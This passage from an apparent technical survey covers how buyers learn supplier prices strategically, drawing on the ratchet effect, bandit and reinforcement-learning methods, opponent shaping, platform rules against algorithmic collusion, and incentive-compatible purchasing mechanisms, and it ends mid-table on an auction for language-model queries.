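Naive buyers make probing more attractive. In the two-round example with $d=1$, a first price of 10 sells only to naive brokers with the high value. Charging 10 first earns the supplier more than charging 6 twice only if more than six in seven brokers are naive. Patel and colleagues study a two-round game in which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They find that if less than about 63 percent of buyers are sophisticated, the supplier starts high and then lowers its price, mainly to earn more from naive buyers. If the share is larger, the supplier starts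 low, then raises its price, and earns less.

A few naive buyers in a mostly sophisticated population can reduce the supplier's revenue further. Naive buyers always refuse prices above their value, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a low value, which leads sophisticated buyers to refuse more often. A sophisticated buyer can benefit from this even if it never meets a naive one.

Over a long relationship, however, naive buyers can help the supplier. If all buyers are sophisticated and patient, and the lowest value a buyer might place on the good is zero, earlier work predicts an equilibrium in which the supplier gives the good away every day. Patel and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears if any buyers are naive. They also find equilibria in which the supplier learns from purchases and earns a sizable share of what it could earn by committing to prices in advance, even if naive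 buyers are very rare. A buyer should therefore not count on refusals to keep the price near the minimum for years, even though models with only sophisticated buyers suggest they would.

### Suppliers that hide their costs

In many procurement markets the buyer names the price, and the ratchet effect hurts the buyer, much as it hurt the central planner. Suppose a broker values a bracket at 10 dollars, and the supplier's cost is 0 or 4 dollars with equal probability. The broker makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in each of two rounds.

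If a supplier with no costs accepts a first offer below 4 dollars, the broker learns that it has no costs and offers it nothing above cost in the second round. If the supplier refuses, it looks like one with a cost of 4 dollars, and the broker offers it 4 dollars in the second round. If the supplier gives the second round a weight of $d$, it therefore accepts only first offers of at least $4d$ dollars. A supplier that cares equally about both rounds never accepts a first offer below 4 dollars, so the broker learns nothing about its cost. As before, a broker that does not discount gains from a low first offer only if $d$ is below 1/2.

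Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a similar problem in which a firm knows its own ability and chooses how hard to work. The client sees the firm's cost or profit and then writes a new contract. They prove that no first-period contract makes every type of firm reveal its ability, and that firms of different ability often behave alike.

A buyer may also be uncertain about quality, which it can learn only by buying. *Sequential Procurement with Contractual and Experimental Learning* (Gur, Macnamara and Saban, 2019) models a seller that knows both its cost and its usual quality, and a buyer that makes an offer in each period but cannot commit to later ones. The buyer can learn from a high offer, which leads to a sale and lets it observe quality, or from a low offer, which may separate low-cost sellers from high-cost ones but risks losing the sale.

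If both types of seller are better than the buyer's outside option, the buyer starts with high offers and collects evidence on quality. Once it has enough, it may move to lower offers that some sellers accept and others refuse. If only one type is better than the outside option, the buyer learns either from evidence on quality or from whether sellers accept its offers, but not from both.

Gur and colleagues also find that being able to observe quality can leave the buyer worse off. In an ordinary bandit problem, more information never hurts a buyer that uses it well. But a strategic seller knows the buyer will use what it observes to set later offers, and changes its decisions accordingly.

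### Evidence from consumer and advertising markets

The theory matters most when suppliers use what they know about their customers. Devanur and colleagues list magazine subscriptions, online shops that identify returning customers, and government and corporate procurement among the markets where firms set prices based on past purchases.

The best measurements concern consumers. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, draws on two field experiments. In the first, Dubé and Misra estimated that personalized prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19 percent compared with the best uniform price. Total consumer surplus fell by 23 percent, although more than 60 percent of customers got a lower price. The study based prices on customers' characteristics instead of their past refusals, so it measures the value of knowing what a buyer will pay, however the supplier finds out.

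In the second experiment, Anderson and Simester studied customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm then discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8 percent fewer orders over the next 28 months. The effect extended to other product categories and was largest among the firm's best customers. A supplier that wants to keep a large account therefore has a reason to limit price differences that the buyer can discover.

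In online advertising, sellers commonly use auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid or a minimum called the reserve price, whichever is higher. When there is only one bidder, as in a sizable share of auctions on advertising exchanges, the reserve price is a posted price. If the exchange learns the reserve from an advertiser's own bids, the advertiser gains by bidding less. Amin and colleagues cite evidence from Edelman and Ostrovsky that bidders in search advertising behaved strategically and that this reduced the seller's revenue.

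Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020) study how an auctioneer can learn reserve prices from past bids when bidders may bid less to lower their future reserves. With several similar bidders, the auctioneer can base each bidder's reserve on the others' bids, so that nobody can lower their own reserve this way. This does not work for a specialized product with one regular buyer.

### Pricing agents and buying agents

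AI agents can now negotiate on both sides of a sale. The language models tested as sellers in *PrefBench* (2026) were poor at finding out what a buyer would pay. They negotiated over packages of vehicle options with simulated buyers, without knowing how much each buyer would pay or how patient each one was. Over 7,500 negotiations, the models closed more than 99 percent of deals, but the best model's average profit was only slightly higher than that of a seller acting at random. A simple rule that made gradual concessions earned far more. Such a high deal rate suggests that the models often sold for less than the buyer would have paid.

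In Xie's theoretical model, two agents can fail to trade even if both follow the same fairness rule. For example, the seller's agent might promise to leave the buyer 20 percent of a bracket's value, and the buyer's agent might insist on 20 percent. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 10 dollars and the buyer's agent estimates it at 9, the seller's agent asks for 8 dollars and the buyer's agent will pay no more than 7.20. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not make them trade, because they would still disagree about the value. Xie also assumes that an offer above the buyer's limit damages the relationship even if the buyer refuses it, which gives the seller's agent a reason not to probe that limit too aggressively.

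A buying agent may reveal its user's willingness to pay before it buys anything. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones by talking with a seller's agent. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most that the buyer would pay. The true maximum ranged from 50 to 500 dollars. In half of the 720 conversations, the buying agent had a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels a lot, but no budget. In the other half, it had an exact budget and instructions to keep it secret.

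With the descriptions, the estimates rose by a dollar for each extra dollar of true willingness to pay and were off by an average of 48 dollars. With the secret budgets, they rose by only 21 cents per dollar and were off by an average of 92 dollars. Removing all mentions of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations made little difference, because the agent's questions and its reactions to prices still reflected the description.

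The experiment did not test whether a seller would use the estimates to charge more. But if one did, refusing to buy would be a weak defense, since the seller would already have estimated the buyer's value from the conversation. Alavi and Nozari suggest passing requests through an anonymous intermediary, changing the description from one purchase to the next, or combining the requests of several consumers. A broker that buys for many clients can act as the intermediary and combine requests, as long as it does not pass on its clients' descriptions.

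## Tracking price changes or modelling the suppliers

To keep learning while prices move, a buyer can either treat every change as drift and rely on recent prices, or model how suppliers react to its orders and plan several orders ahead. Tracking prices needs less data and works well when prices don't depend on the buyer's orders. But only with a model of the suppliers can the buyer predict that ordering elsewhere now will lower a supplier's price later.

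### Treating every change as drift

A bandit algorithm can forget old results in several ways. With a sliding window, it averages only the most recent rounds. With discounting, it keeps all rounds but gives older ones less weight. With change detection, it runs an ordinary bandit method, tests the results for a shift and starts again when it finds one.

A buyer that forgets too slowly relies on outdated prices, but forgetting too quickly leaves it with only a few noisy results. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window length gives UCB the best possible growth rate of regret, even if the market changes at most once. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) points out that the right window or discount factor also depends on the number of changes. A buyer rarely knows that number beforehand. Change detection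 is meant to work without it, but according to *DARLING* (2026) some versions still need a threshold based on how much the market changes.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure the total movement in a market by

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i\,\bigl|\mu_{i,t+1}-\mu_{i,t}\bigr|,$$

where $\mu_{i,t}$ is the expected surplus from supplier $i$ in round $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The variation budget $V_T$ is an upper limit on this total. They compare the buyer with one that picks the best supplier in every single round, a much stricter benchmark than the best fixed supplier. The lowest regret that any buyer can guarantee then grows at the rate mentioned earlier for bandits with a variation budget, $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a small logarithmic factor in $K$. The rate comes from the following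 worst case:

1. Divide the rounds into batches of length $\Delta$. In each batch, one supplier, chosen at random, is better than the others by about $1/\sqrt\Delta$.
2. This gap is too small for the buyer to find the better supplier reliably within the batch, so it loses about $\Delta\times 1/\sqrt\Delta=\sqrt\Delta$ per batch.
3. Over $T/\Delta$ batches, the loss is about $T/\sqrt\Delta$.
4. Each new batch uses up about $1/\sqrt\Delta$ of the variation budget, so the shortest batches the budget allows have length $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$. With that length, the loss is about $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

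A simple algorithm matches this rate by restarting EXP3 at regular intervals. With two suppliers, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 3, it restarts every 249 rounds. The buyer has to choose the budget in advance, and overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. By the formula of Besbes and colleagues, a budget eight times too large doubles the regret bound, while one eight times too small quadruples it.

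### Why the bound fails when purchases move prices

Besbes and colleagues assume that expected returns do not depend on the buyer's past choices. The earlier example with two suppliers breaks this assumption, because each order to A raises A's price by 1 dollar and each order to B lowers it by 1 dollar, within a range of 5 to 10 dollars. The surplus there ranges from 0 to 5 dollars, so a change of 1 dollar counts as 0.2 on the scaled measure. If the buyer alternates between A and B, the price moves every round and the total variation is about $0.2T$. The bound becomes

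$$(2\times 0.2\,T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\approx 0.74\,T,$$

or about 3.70 dollars per round, ignoring constants. No buyer can average more than 3.50 dollars in this market, so the bound rules out nothing. More rounds do not help, because the variation grows as fast as $T$. An algorithm set for this much variation would restart every four rounds and never learn anything lasting. Only a buyer that stops changing its orders keeps the variation small, since A's price then stays at 5 or 10 dollars.

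The benchmark is also misleading. A perfect tracker always buys at the lower of the two current prices, so it is the same as the cheapest-offer rule. It has no regret against this benchmark but earns a dollar less per round than the patient rule.

### Returns that change only when the buyer chooses an option

The rested bandit is a middle case between drift and full price response. An option's return changes only when the buyer chooses it, whereas in a restless bandit returns change whatever the buyer does. A supplier resembles a rested option if its costs rise with every order it fills, or fall as its workers gain practice.

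If buying from a supplier can only raise that supplier's price, taking the cheapest offer is optimal, because the buyer then gets the cheapest units available from all suppliers. This case is also easy to learn. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of UCB that adjusts how much past data it uses. When returns only fall, its regret is near the best possible, whether the buyer's choices or outside events cause the fall, and it works without being told which. In a market where prices only go up, a buyer can therefore learn well without separating its own effect on prices from outside changes.

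Earlier results show that no algorithm can do this if returns can also rise. Suppose B always charges 8 dollars, while C starts at 9 and cuts its price by 50 cents after each order until it reaches 4. A buyer that always takes the cheapest current offer never tries C and pays 800 dollars for 100 units. Buying only from C costs 427.50 dollars, although the first two units cost more than they would from B. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) describes such problems as harder than those with ordinary drift. The natural benchmark is the best sequence of orders, and *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) notes that regret against it is the same as policy regret.

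In *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024) also let choosing one option change the return from another. But they study returns that only rise or only fall, whereas supplier A's price rises after an order to A and falls after an order to B.

*A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2021) models something closer to supplier A. The return from an option depends on how long the buyer has been choosing it without a break, or how long ago the buyer stopped. In one example, the first option returns 1 after a rest and a small amount $\epsilon$ if chosen again at once, and the second always returns 0. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, always choosing the option with the higher current return gives a total of about 101, while alternating between the two gives 5,000.

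With two options, the best rule eventually repeats a fixed pattern. With many options, finding the best rule is computationally intractable, but repeating a pattern of length $d$ loses at most about $K/d$ per round compared with it. Laforgue and colleagues learn a good pattern by trying blocks of choices and ignoring the first result from each option in a block, because that result still depends on the previous block. Their regret is of order $KT^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

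Their model still does not quite describe A because it leaves out A's current price. The same alternating pattern leads to different prices depending on where A's price starts.

### Making the price part of the state

If A's price is the state, the example becomes a Markov decision process with six states, one for each whole-dollar price from 5 to 10 dollars. Each order earns a surplus of $10-p$ from A at price $p$, or 2 from B, and determines A's next price. The table shows the long-run value of each order with a discount factor of 0.9, assuming the buyer orders optimally afterwards.

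| A's price | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from A | 35.79 | 33.51 | 31.36 | 29.32 | 27.39 | 26.39 |
| Buy from B | 34.21 | 34.21 | 32.79 | 31.51 | 30.36 | 29.32 |

Buying from A is better only when A charges 5 dollars, so the best rule is to buy from A only at its lowest price. A less patient buyer, with a discount factor below 2/3, would do better to accept 6 dollars too.

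A buyer that doesn't know how A sets its price can find this rule by Q-learning, the method of the simulated sellers described earlier. After placing order $a$ in state $s$, earning $r$ and seeing the next state $s'$, it updates its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the order's long-run value:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Bigr],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The next table follows a buyer with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$ whose estimates all start at zero and which sometimes explores.

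| Round | A's price | Order to | Surplus | Next price | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | A | 3 | 8 | A at 7: 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | B | 2 | 7 | B at 8: 1.68 |
| 3 | 7 | B | 2 | 6 | B at 7: 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | B | 2 | 5 | B at 6: 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | A | 5 | 6 | A at 5: 2.95 |
| 6 | 6 | B | 2 | 5 | B at 6: 2.83 |
| 7 | 5 | A | 5 | 6 | A at 5: 5.25 |
| 8 | 6 | A | 4 | 7 | A at 6: 2.68 |
| 9 | 7 | B | 2 | 6 | B at 7: 2.77 |

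After round 3, buying from A at 7 dollars still looks better than buying from B, because the buyer has not yet seen what a lower price is worth. In round 5, it buys at 5 dollars for the first time. In round 6, the estimate for buying from B at 6 dollars rises because that order brings the price back to 5, and by round 9 the estimate for B at 7 has risen as a result. All estimates are still far below their true values, but at 5, 6 and 7 dollars the right supplier already has the higher estimate.

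If the buyer keeps trying every order in every state and lowers its learning rate in a suitable way, the estimates converge to the true values. But the table of estimates soon becomes too large. Ten suppliers with six possible prices each have about 60 million price combinations. Programs then replace the table with a neural network. Rawat warns that the general convergence guarantees do not extend to such approximations, which can settle on a poor rule without any sign of a problem.

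### When the suppliers learn too

Even with a small table, the guarantee holds only if the same order at the same price always has the same effect, which is not the case when the supplier is also learning.

Suppose the buyer has learned the true values and buys from A only at 5 dollars, but A then stops cutting its price at 6. The buyer orders from B, expecting A's price to fall to 5, and it stays at 6. With $\alpha=0.5$, the estimated value of ordering from B when A charges 6 drops from 34.21 to 33.50, just below the 33.51 for buying from A. The buyer is now willing to pay 6 dollars after a single round. With $\alpha=0.1$, this takes six rounds. A supplier that occasionally tries holding its price will learn that the buyer eventually accepts it.

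When the buyer and suppliers both keep adjusting, neither side has a fixed problem to solve. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how each change in one program's strategy changes the best strategy for the others. These strategies may settle, or they may keep cycling.

Some simulations reduce the problem by training competing programs together. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma, 2026) compared four methods for three competing sellers, each with ten random starting points. Sellers that learned independently earned an average profit of 0.62, with a standard deviation of 1.12 across starting points. The best method, which used information about the whole market during training, earned 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.72. The difference in average profit is smaller than its standard error of about 0.42, so the experiment is better evidence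 that this method makes profits more stable than that it raises them. Another method that used market-wide information in training failed to make a profit. A buyer usually cannot see its suppliers' private information, so this kind of training is possible only in a simulator.

A supplier's hidden memory causes a different problem. If A cuts its price only after two refusals in a row, the buyer cannot tell from a price of 6 dollars whether the next refusal will bring a cut. The buyer can solve this by adding its last order to the state, but there is no such easy solution if the supplier also uses Q-learning. A seller that chooses among 15 prices and remembers the last pair of prices keeps 3,375 estimates, all of which can affect its next price. The buyer then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which it sees only part of the state and has to infer the rest from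 its history.

### Slower updates and leader-follower training

One remedy is for one side to change its rule much more slowly than the other. A broker could keep its purchasing rule for three months while suppliers adjust their prices every day. It would then judge the rule by the last few weeks and change it slightly. This lets the broker see roughly the prices each rule eventually leads to, as in the blocking method for policy regret.

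*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero et al., 2022) cites a guarantee by Frankel and colleagues for followers that keep learning while the leader changes its decisions. The guarantee requires the followers' behavior to change smoothly, which rules out suppliers that react sharply to losing an order by one cent. Slow updates also take a long time, since a broker that spends three months on each rule needs five years to try 20.

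A simulator removes the wait. In leader-follower training, the leader can be a buyer or a platform, and the training repeats four steps:

1. The leader picks a candidate rule.
2. Simulated suppliers start from scratch and learn against this rule for many rounds. The leader earns no reward during this time.
3. The suppliers stop learning. The leader plays against their finished strategies and records its return.
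4. The leader adjusts its rule toward higher returns and goes back to the first step.

This turns the problem back into one with a fixed environment. The suppliers' estimates become part of the hidden state, and their learning algorithm determines how that state changes. The leader must use the same rule in steps 2 and 3. Otherwise it could promise large orders while the suppliers learn and withdraw them when its own return counts. With this restriction, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the best rule in the combined problem is also the best rule to commit to, provided that real suppliers learn as the simulated ones do. They also show that learning only from step 3 can move the leader's rule in the wrong direction, because it ignores how the leader's behavior in step 2 affected what the suppliers learned.

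In one experiment, a buyer and a seller traded ammunition while each played the video game *Space Invaders*. One of them, the leader, committed to a pricing rule, and the other, the follower, responded to it. The follower was trained beforehand against many such rules so that it would not need retraining for each new one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average price was 0.656 when the seller committed first and 0.235 when the buyer did. The follower's skill at the game did not prevent it from getting a worse price when the leader had planned for its response.

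### Anticipating the other side's next update

A buyer can also keep updating at full speed and take into account how each change will affect what the supplier learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds this effect to an ordinary learning step. Let $J_1$ be the buyer's return, $\theta_1$ a number that describes its rule, and $\theta_2$ the supplier's rule after its next update. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) splits the effect of changing $\theta_1$ into two parts, which for single numbers are

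$$\frac{dJ_1}{d\theta_1}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\theta_1}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{d\theta_2}{d\theta_1}}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

An ordinary learner uses only the direct part.

Suppose B charges 8 dollars for an item worth 10, and A can make it for 4. The buyer gives A a share $\tfrac12+b(8-p)$ of its orders, where $p$ is A's price and $b$ measures how strongly the buyer reacts to price. If A also charges 8, the buyer earns 2 dollars per order whatever $b$ is, so an ordinary learner has no reason to change $b$. But $b$ affects what A does next. Suppose A changes its price by half the derivative of its expected profit per order with respect to $p$. With $b=0.1$, A raises its price to 8.05 dollars, and the buyer's surplus falls to about 1.98 dollars per order. With $b=0.2$, A cuts its price to 7.85, and the surplus rises to about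 2.08. LOLA takes A's response into account, so it makes the buyer more sensitive to price even when both suppliers charge the same price.

To do this, LOLA has to know how the supplier learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA's calculations are noisy and that it looks only one update ahead. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), which Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2022, avoids these problems by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. In each round, the program chooses a complete strategy and lets the opponent learn from it, and it tries to maximize its total reward over all rounds. It doesn't need a model of the opponent, but it has to practice on many complete runs of the opponent's learning.

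Most of the tests use small games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *AI Finds A Way*, LOLA rediscovered tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), and M-FOS found a strategy that game theorists had identified only recently.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) repeated several of these tests with mixed results. LOLA again did much better than ordinary learners, averaging −1.04 against −1.98, almost exactly as first published. In two of three runs, M-FOS again exploited an ordinary learner, but when it trained against copies of itself, only one of three runs reached the target based on the original results. There is therefore better evidence that such methods work against a simple supplier than against one that is also trying to shape the buyer.

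A newer method, Advantage Alignment, works with more than two players and with large neural networks. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which adds the other players' gains to a program's own, weighted by how well the program has done recently. A buyer using this method would favor actions that also help its suppliers after a run of good deals, and actions that hurt them after a run of bad ones.

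### Platforms trained against learning sellers

The closest tests of a learning buyer with learning suppliers involve shopping platforms, which choose which sellers' offers customers see. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) trained a platform to maximize consumer surplus, which is what purchases are worth to customers minus what they pay. Two Q-learning sellers, each with a cost of 1, chose among five prices from 0.95 to 2.10. The platform set a price ceiling and hid any seller whose price was above it. In each training episode, the sellers adapted to the platform's rule for 50,000 rounds, and the next 30 rounds determined the platform's score. Training took 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 episodes.

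When the platform and the sellers learned side by side, the platform did no better than the best existing hand-designed rule. In ten runs with leader-follower training, consumer surplus came close to its maximum of just over 0.94, and both sellers charged about 1.24, the lowest available price above cost. The platform learned equally well without access to the sellers' internal estimates.

At the end of the 50,000 rounds, the sellers were still choosing about 60 percent of their prices at random, though random pricing was turned off for the 30 scored rounds. Sellers that choose prices at random this often have little chance to learn to coordinate, while the hand-designed rules faced sellers that had finished learning. This could make the learned rules look better than they are. But a ceiling just above cost leaves sellers only one profitable price, so longer learning would probably not have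 changed the outcome.

A platform that knows the sellers' costs hardly needs reinforcement learning to find such a ceiling, but setting a rule without knowing them is harder. When Brero and colleagues raised the cost to 1.38 or 1.67 after training, the fixed ceiling produced no consumer surplus because no seller could sell at a profit. They then let the ceiling depend on the posted prices, and had the sellers quote random prices in 40 percent of the scored training rounds. With the resulting rule, the platform showed more of the expensive offers. The rule worked much better at the higher costs and still limited collusion at the original cost.

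In the October 2026 version of their paper, Gerstgrasser and colleagues include uncertainty about the sellers' cost in the training. The cost is either 1.0 or 1.5, and the platform sees only prices. The sellers choose among 15 prices, and each training run uses 20,000 complete rounds of seller learning. The table shows consumer surplus averaged over the two costs.

| Platform's rule | Consumer surplus |
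|---|---|
| Best fixed ceiling, 1.55 | 0.643 |
| Learned rule, mean of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Learned rule, median of 25 runs | 0.743 |
| Simple rule based on the lower price | 0.736 |
| Best learned rule | 0.755 |

The learned rules beat the fixed ceiling by 8.4 percent on average, but five of the 25 runs ended up below it. The simple rule in the fourth row, which sets the ceiling at the lower of the two posted prices but keeps it between 1.31 and 1.55, did better than the average learned rule. The best learned rules worked in a similar way and beat the simple rule slightly because they led low-cost sellers to 1.31 more reliably. The platform gained mainly from rewarding undercutting at high prices, using a kind of rule that a person could have written by hand.

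### Simulated and real suppliers

A buyer trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the sellers' side. Its simulation had four sellers, each setting weekly prices for five products over two years, and predicted demand with a model trained on a British gift retailer's sales from 2009 to 2011. Sellers that followed ordinary pricing rules earned an average of £22,817 each, while sellers that used a form of Q-learning earned £997,669.

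The demand model explains much of this difference. It predicted that a 10 percent price increase would reduce sales by only about 0.7 percent, so several of the learning methods raised prices from one episode to the next. Hazenberg and colleagues acknowledge that real customers in many markets would not tolerate these increases. A simulator that correctly predicts sales at past prices can still be badly wrong about sales at prices nobody has charged.

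A buyer can fail in the same way. Suppose it learns in a simulator to buy from A only at 5 dollars, but the real A never charges less than 6. The buyer will always order from B and earn 2 dollars per round. It would earn 2.50 with the cheapest-offer rule, which needs no training, and 3 with the best rule for the real market.

Continuing to learn after training ends doesn't necessarily help the buyer. If supplier A stops at 6 dollars because its costs are 5.50, the buyer should accept. If A's costs are 4 dollars and it is only testing the buyer, the buyer may do better to hold out, because A earns nothing while it waits. The buyer sees the same prices in both cases, so a buyer that adapts quickly will accept 6 dollars either way.

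Training against many kinds of suppliers makes such failures less likely, as random prices did in Brero and colleagues' experiment. But those sellers all used Q-learning, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether their rules would work against other algorithms. There is also little evidence on how learning buyers cope with learning suppliers, because in many simulations only the sellers learn. In Mastio, Saves and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets*, for instance, sellers of industrial by-products learn to set their prices, while each buyer picks the best offer that doesn't exceed a fixed multiple of the market price.

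Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend testing a trained rule on conditions it wasn't trained on, then monitoring and retraining it after deployment. A broker could first use the rule for a small, randomly chosen group of suppliers and the cheapest-offer rule for the rest. Each supplier should stay in the same group long enough to adapt, since a rule that depends on suppliers' price responses may look poor in its first weeks.

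## Buying rules that make honest pricing pay

A buyer can make honest pricing its suppliers' best option by choosing a suitable buying rule in advance and telling them what it is. If it only reacts to suppliers, it has to guess what they will do next.

Suppose a broker buys from a single supplier over two rounds. It needs one bracket in each round and values each bracket at 10 dollars. Four in five suppliers can make a bracket for 5 dollars and the rest need 7, but the broker cannot tell which kind it faces. Both sides care equally about both rounds. If the broker commits to offering 5 dollars each time, a low-cost supplier gains nothing by refusing, and the broker earns an average of 0.8 × 5 × 2 = 8 dollars. Without commitment, this plan fails because of the ratchet effect, as some low-cost suppliers would refuse the first 5 dollars to get 7 later. The broker's best plan is then to offer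 7 dollars first and 5 afterwards, which earns an average of 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 dollars.

To earn the extra dollar, the broker must be willing to act against its own interest. After a refusal, it knows that the supplier's cost is 7 dollars and that offering 7 would earn it 3, but it has to offer 5 again.

The suppliers have to know the rule and believe that the buyer will keep to it. The buyer can write the rule into contracts, run it as software that purchasing staff cannot override, and let an outsider audit the results. The rule should depend only on things both sides can check, such as delivered quantities and test scores. The buyer also has to find a good rule. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that choosing the best commitment requires knowing the other side's payoffs, which a buyer usually has to learn from the suppliers.

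### Asking for the second-best value

Suppliers can share a low-regret buyer's orders and leave the buyer with almost nothing, but Braverman and colleagues also give a purchasing rule that prevents this if each supplier follows its own interest. As before, each order creates a value that only the supplier sees, and the supplier decides how much to pass on. Here the supplier may pass on more than the order created. Each supplier knows its own average value, but the buyer does not.

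1. Buy once from each supplier. The amount $w_i$ that supplier $i$ passes on counts as its report of its average value.
2. Find the supplier with the highest report, and note the second-highest report, $w'$.
3. Tell the top supplier what $w'$ is and buy from it in nearly all the remaining rounds. It must pass on exactly $w'$ each time. If it ever passes on a different amount, drop it at once. If it never does, place one more order and let it keep everything.
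4. Buy once from each of the other suppliers and ask for nothing.
5. Reward each supplier with further orders, $u+\ln w_i$ of them on average, and let it keep everything. The constant $u$ is large enough to make this number positive for every honest report.

Suppose supplier A creates an average of 1 dollar per order and supplier B creates 80 cents. A passes 80 cents on to the buyer in more than 9,990 of 10,000 rounds, and the buyer collects about 7,995 dollars in total.

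The last step makes honesty a dominant strategy, which means that it is best for each supplier whatever the others do. When a supplier with average value $\mu$ raises its report $w$ by one cent, it passes on one cent more and gets additional reward orders worth $\mu/w$ cents to it. It therefore gains from raising its report only while $w<\mu$. If B reported 1 dollar instead of 80 cents, it would pass on 20 cents more for reward orders worth about 18 cents. B would not want to win the main contract with an even higher report, because it would then have to pass on A's full dollar each time. A cannot lower its payment by reporting less, because the payment depends on B's report.

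Here too, the buyer has to commit to placing the reward orders. When they come due, it would earn more by continuing to buy from A at 80 cents. But if the suppliers expected it to do that, they would have no reason to report honestly.

The rule guarantees the buyer at least $\mu'T-o(T)$, where $\mu'$ is the second-highest average value. A variant covers markets in which some suppliers pass on all the value they create. The buyer then gets, per round, nearly the best average value among those suppliers or the second-best among the strategic ones, whichever is higher.

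No rule that gives every supplier a dominant strategy can guarantee more in the worst case. Suppose the buyer also wants half of A's advantage over B. B creates 50 cents per order, and A creates 62.5, 75, 87.5 or 100 cents, but only A knows which. A can act as if its value were one step lower and keep the extra 12.5 cents on every order it would get at that lower value. To prevent this, the buyer has to leave A at least as much profit for being honest. The more orders A gets at one value, the more profit the buyer has to leave it at the next higher value. To collect half the advantage at all four values, the buyer would have to give A at least 50, 75, 92 and 104 percent of the orders, and it can't give more than 100 percent. Braverman and colleagues prove that the same happens for any fixed share of the advantage, however small, if the steps are fine enough. A buyer with a good idea of A's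 value can still do better on average, for example by demanding 90 cents when A is very likely to create a dollar.

The rule's main weakness is that the buyer learns only at the start. If B later improves and creates 95 cents per order, the buyer still receives 80. If A's value falls to 70 cents, A stops paying and the buyer drops it, with no plan for finding the best replacement. The buyer could ask for new reports from time to time, but Braverman and colleagues warn that continual learning may allow collusion.

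Suppliers could also collude under the original rule, because a dominant strategy protects the buyer only against suppliers that act alone. If B reports nearly zero, A owes almost nothing for the whole contract and can pay B a share of the roughly 8,000 dollars it saves.

### A reverse auction for language-model queries

In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) designed a platform that buys answers from language model providers and keeps learning about those providers as it buys. The user sets a minimum average quality, $q_{\min}$. The providers do not know at first what a typical query in the user's task will cost them to answer, and the platform does not know how good their answers will be. In each round, the providers bid before they see the query. The platform then picks a provider, scores its answer between 0 and 1, and sets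 the payment.

Let $m_i$ be the number of queries that provider $i$ has answered, $\hat q_i$ its average score and $b_i$ its bid. With $N$ providers, the platform calculates a margin of error for each,

$$\beta(m_i)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m_i}\ln\frac{2\pi^2Nm_i^2}{3\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the margins fail. After one query to each provider, every round $t$ works as follows:

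1. Exclude every provider for which $\hat q_i+\beta(m_i)$ is below $q_{\min}$. The rest may still be good enough.
2. If any of the rest has answered fewer than $k(t/N)^\alpha$ queries, choose one of these at random and pay it $c_{\max}$, the highest possible cost of a query. This forced exploration ignores the bids.
3. Otherwise, choose the provider with the lowest $b_i-c_{\max}\beta(m_i)$. The deduction favors providers that the platform knows less well.
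4. Pay the winner the highest bid with which it would still have won, up to $c_{\max}$:

$$P_i=c_{\max}\beta(m_i)+\min_{j\ne i}\bigl(b_j-c_{\max}\beta(m_j)\bigr).$$

The minimum covers only providers that the platform has not excluded.

The table shows an invented round with three providers after 30,000 queries. The minimum quality is 0.80, $c_{\max}$ is 10 cents and $\delta$ is 0.05. With $k=2$ and $\alpha=3/4$, forced exploration applies only to providers with fewer than about 2,000 queries, so the bids determine the outcome of this round.

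| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 22,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
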